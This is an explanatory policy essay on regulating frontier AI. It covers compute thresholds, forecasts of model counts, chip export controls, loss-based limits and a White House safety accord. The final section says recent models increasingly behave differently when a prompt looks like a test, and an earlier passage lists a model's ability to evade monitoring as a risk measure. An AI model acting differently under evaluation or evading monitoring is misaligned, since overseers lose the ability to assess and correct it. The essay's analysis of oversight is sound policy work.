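In April 2025 about 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103–306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They expected 45–148 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. (Both ranges are 90% intervals.)

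They first estimated how fast the total computing used for AI would grow. Training compute had grown 6.3-fold a year in their data, while a separate forecast put future growth in AI computing at 3.4-fold a year. They gave the forecast three times as much weight, for an average of 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

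The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90% of it, and the next tenfold band took 8.6%. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue, and drew models at random from each band until they had used up its compute. Since models in the higher band are about ten times as large and get about ten times the compute, each band holds roughly the same number of models. The median forecast for the top band is 14–16 new models a year, which gives a shortcut:

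new models above the EU threshold per year ≈ 15 × log10(largest run / 10^25)

The table starts from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest run in their data for 2024.

| Yearly growth of the largest run | New models above 10^25 FLOP, 2025–2028 | New models in 2028 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 127 | 45 |
| 2-fold | 80 | 27 |
| None | 35 | 9 |

Adding the 30 or so existing models to the first row gives 157, close to the published median, so the shortcut is accurate enough to show the effect of slower growth. The number of models above the threshold would still rise every year. Even if nobody trained a model larger than the largest from 2024, about nine a year would cross the threshold as more developers repeated what the leaders had done.

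A funding shortage would probably also reduce the number of developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 if recent trends continue. Its conservative scenario allows for fewer developers by assuming that the largest computing cluster never costs more than $30 billion and that only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Under those assumptions, the projection falls to 61 models, about a quarter as many but still far more than in 2025.

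Both forecasts are rough guides to regulators' workload. They draw on a database of notable models that misses many smaller ones, and some models above the threshold will never be sold in Europe. The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP may also be too high, because Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that.

Regulators could keep the number of covered models steady by moving the threshold. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, which would bring in 6–35 new models a year. But the rules' coverage of other models would depend on one company's spending. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If someone trained a model with 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about what the largest site could perform in 100 days, the threshold would rise to 3.6 × 10^26, and most of 2026's Claude models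 would be exempt despite being no less dangerous than before.

### What a count of operations leaves out

Some kinds of training add far more capability per operation than others. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored about 10% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after. The reinforcement learning took only a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so it would raise the total compute counted under a law by only 20%.

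The total may not include all the compute that developers use. Microsoft used about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget to generate synthetic data, which is text written by another model. The EU counts that compute, but Biden's order did not. Developers also train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and may generate millions of answers in the process. Epoch AI found that regulators' counting methods left out this work.

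Training compute is especially hard to count for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. For example, the large model might take 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one another 8 × 10^24. If regulators count only the small model's own training, it falls below both the EU and California thresholds. If they include the large model's training, every model distilled from it exceeds both, even one small enough to run on a phone.

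A model's abilities also depend partly on what people attach to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, gives a model tools and access to outside data, which makes it much better at programming with no extra training. A developer could release a model below the threshold and then improve the product around it for years.

Epoch AI notes that if better pretraining methods were the only change, regulators could update the threshold from time to time. But nobody knows how much capability each newer technique adds, or how the techniques combine. Epoch AI still considered thresholds useful for identifying which models deserve a closer look. It expected new capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, though that argument is weaker now than it was in 2025.

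### Frontier models below the threshold

A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model under California law, even if it is the best in the world. Anthropic still has duties under California's act if any of its other models exceeds the threshold, which is likely, but a new company could reach the frontier without ever having those duties. The EU threshold works better because it is much lower, so it covers some models that California's misses.

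Even the EU's compute threshold is too high to cover some capable models. Training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that roughly matched Grok 4, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would first have to establish how capable the model was, and the threshold was meant to give regulators a reason to investigate before they had that evidence.

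The same problem would affect an international agreement that monitored only large clusters of chips. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to train a model of fixed capability in 100 days, if training it initially takes 10^26 FLOP. It assumes 40% utilisation and training methods that become six times as efficient each year.

| Years from now | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power |
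|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 49 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 8 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1.4 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 0.2 MW |

Inspectors can find a 49-megawatt site from its power supply and cooling equipment, but a 1.4-megawatt site looks like any other small data centre. If the agreement covered only clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, developers would be able to train this model on a cluster below the limit within about seven months, or a year if methods improved only threefold annually. Governments could lower the limit, but they would soon be inspecting thousands of ordinary businesses.

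An agreement to monitor computing clusters could still delay the spread of a new capability by a year or two, which might be enough time to prepare for it, but could not prevent the spread permanently. Until methods improved, anyone who wanted the capability would need a cluster that inspectors could see, and the most advanced models would probably still need large clusters for experiments.

### Control at the chip factory

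Governments can also restrict the supply of chips, because production depends on so few companies: TSMC, ASML and the three that make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Most of these companies depend on American parts or software, so the United States can require a licence even for chips made in Taiwan. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own limits on equipment in 2023.

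In 2002, 25 manufacturers were at the leading edge, so export controls would have needed the cooperation of many more governments than they do now. Rising fab costs made the controls easier by driving companies out. If fabs became cheap, more countries would build them and the controls would weaken.

How much the controls hurt depends on how fast chips improve. Suppose a country can buy only today's chips. If chips elsewhere deliver 38% more computing per dollar each year, that country will pay five times as much as everyone else for the same computing after five years. If the annual improvement slows to 15%, the country will pay only twice as much. Slower progress also gives Chinese chipmakers a better chance of catching up, because the technology they are trying to match advances less in the meantime.

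Faster progress widens the gap but makes the rules harder to maintain. Under American export rules, a chip's rating is mainly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is roughly 15,800. The October 2023 rules set the main limit at 4,800, which already covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a video-game graphics card. As ordinary products get faster, officials have to raise the limit or restrict more of them. They can also allow sales of older chips. In December 2025, the United States said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers in China.

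Better training methods help a restricted country reach a given capability level, though usually later than its rivals. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model in about 15 months. If they improve threefold a year, it needs about 25 months.

Export controls are also better at limiting a country's total computing power than at preventing any one training run. A country short of chips can still train a good model but may be unable to use it widely. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's needs about 1,700 H100s for 100 days. Serving millions of customers and testing thousands of new ideas take far more computing power, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.

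### Limits on loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a limit based on what a model has learned instead of the compute used to train it. As Kaplan describes the plan, developers would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to exceed a limit until it had reached an agreed milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

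A limit on loss avoids one of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds, because a developer that finds a way to train the same model with half the operations still reaches the limit at the same loss. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, called loss a natural measure for setting limits. Such a limit could also take effect quickly. If it were set 0.05 below the loss of OpenAI's latest model, OpenAI would reach it in about four months at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, compared with more than two years at its earlier pace.

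Anthropic replied in December with three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss by choosing different training data or a different test format. And a limit on pretraining would encourage more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The first objection is well supported, since a limit just below GPT-4o's loss would have allowed all of OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4o to o3. The third follows from the first, because a company barred from improving its pretraining will look for progress elsewhere. Lorica also notes Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the wait building an overhang of better training methods.

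A model's average loss per token can change while its knowledge stays the same. Suppose its total loss on a passage of text is 200. If the developer splits the passage into 250 tokens, the average is 0.80. If the developer splits it into 200 longer tokens and the total is unchanged, the average is 1.00. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. It would be harder to stop a developer from leaving out training text that resembles the test, which would keep the measured loss high while the model improved at other things.

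According to oaoage, Anthropic would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and it plans to share data with OpenAI and others. In September Anthropic said it would also bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The combined measures are harder to manipulate all at once than loss is, but they leave more room for argument about when a company should stop. Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than their exchange might suggest.

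### Research budgets and the White House accord

Dean and Larsen propose limiting the share of computing that developers spend on capabilities research. The limit would cover small experiments as well as large training runs. A company could keep serving its customers and expanding its safety work while progress slowed.

A limit only on the share of computing a company spends on capabilities research would not hold that research down for long. If a company had to cut the share from half to a quarter, and its total computing grew fourfold a year, that research would have as much computing as before within six months. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research, because reinforcement learning can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company under a limit would be tempted to call it safety work. Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it divides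 its computing, but a binding rule would need someone outside the company to check such figures.

On September 30, 2026, six companies reached an accord with the White House that mainly concerns outside checks. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough authority to prevent unintended hacking, accept outside evaluations, and have an independent board committee review progress reports on these controls.

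The commitments cover how companies supervise their models, regardless of how much compute the models took. Sam Altman has suggested that the standards companies develop under the accord could include limits on loss. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

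President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. It doesn't cover Moonshot, DeepSeek or any other company that didn't sign. Breaking a public promise to a president could still hurt a company's chances of getting government contracts and permits for data centres, but the accord doesn't give auditors the power to stop a release if they find a serious problem.

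### If computing gets dearer, or cheaper

AI can become cheaper because each operation costs less or because a model needs fewer operations. These have very different effects on the rules.

| Rule | Operations cost more | Operations cost less | Models need fewer operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Few models to check | Many more models to check | Capable models fall below it |
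| Monitoring large clusters | Easier, with fewer sites | Harder, with more sites | Works only for a few years |
| Export controls | Weaker if chips stop improving | Stronger if rivals can't buy the new chips | Delay rivals but don't stop them |
| Limit on loss | Still works for pretraining | Still works for pretraining | Still works for pretraining |
| Capability tests and audits | Still work | Work if there are enough auditors | Work if there are enough auditors |

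Falling computing costs are a manageable problem for compute thresholds. More models will cross a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the lower cost doesn't make a model trained with that much compute more capable, so regulators mainly need more staff. They could raise the threshold to reduce the work, but only if they thought models at the old level had become safe.

Better methods are a more serious problem for compute rules, and developers short of money would turn to them. Rising costs could therefore make the rules look successful, with few large training runs and few companies to inspect, while models trained below the threshold kept getting more capable.

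Capability tests and audits remain the most effective because they examine the model and the company directly. They cost more per model, and they can fail if a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, as recent models increasingly do. Regulators could keep a low compute threshold as a cheap way to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which duties apply. They could also choose by company revenue, as California already does, though a small developer with a very capable open-weight model would fall below that limit too.
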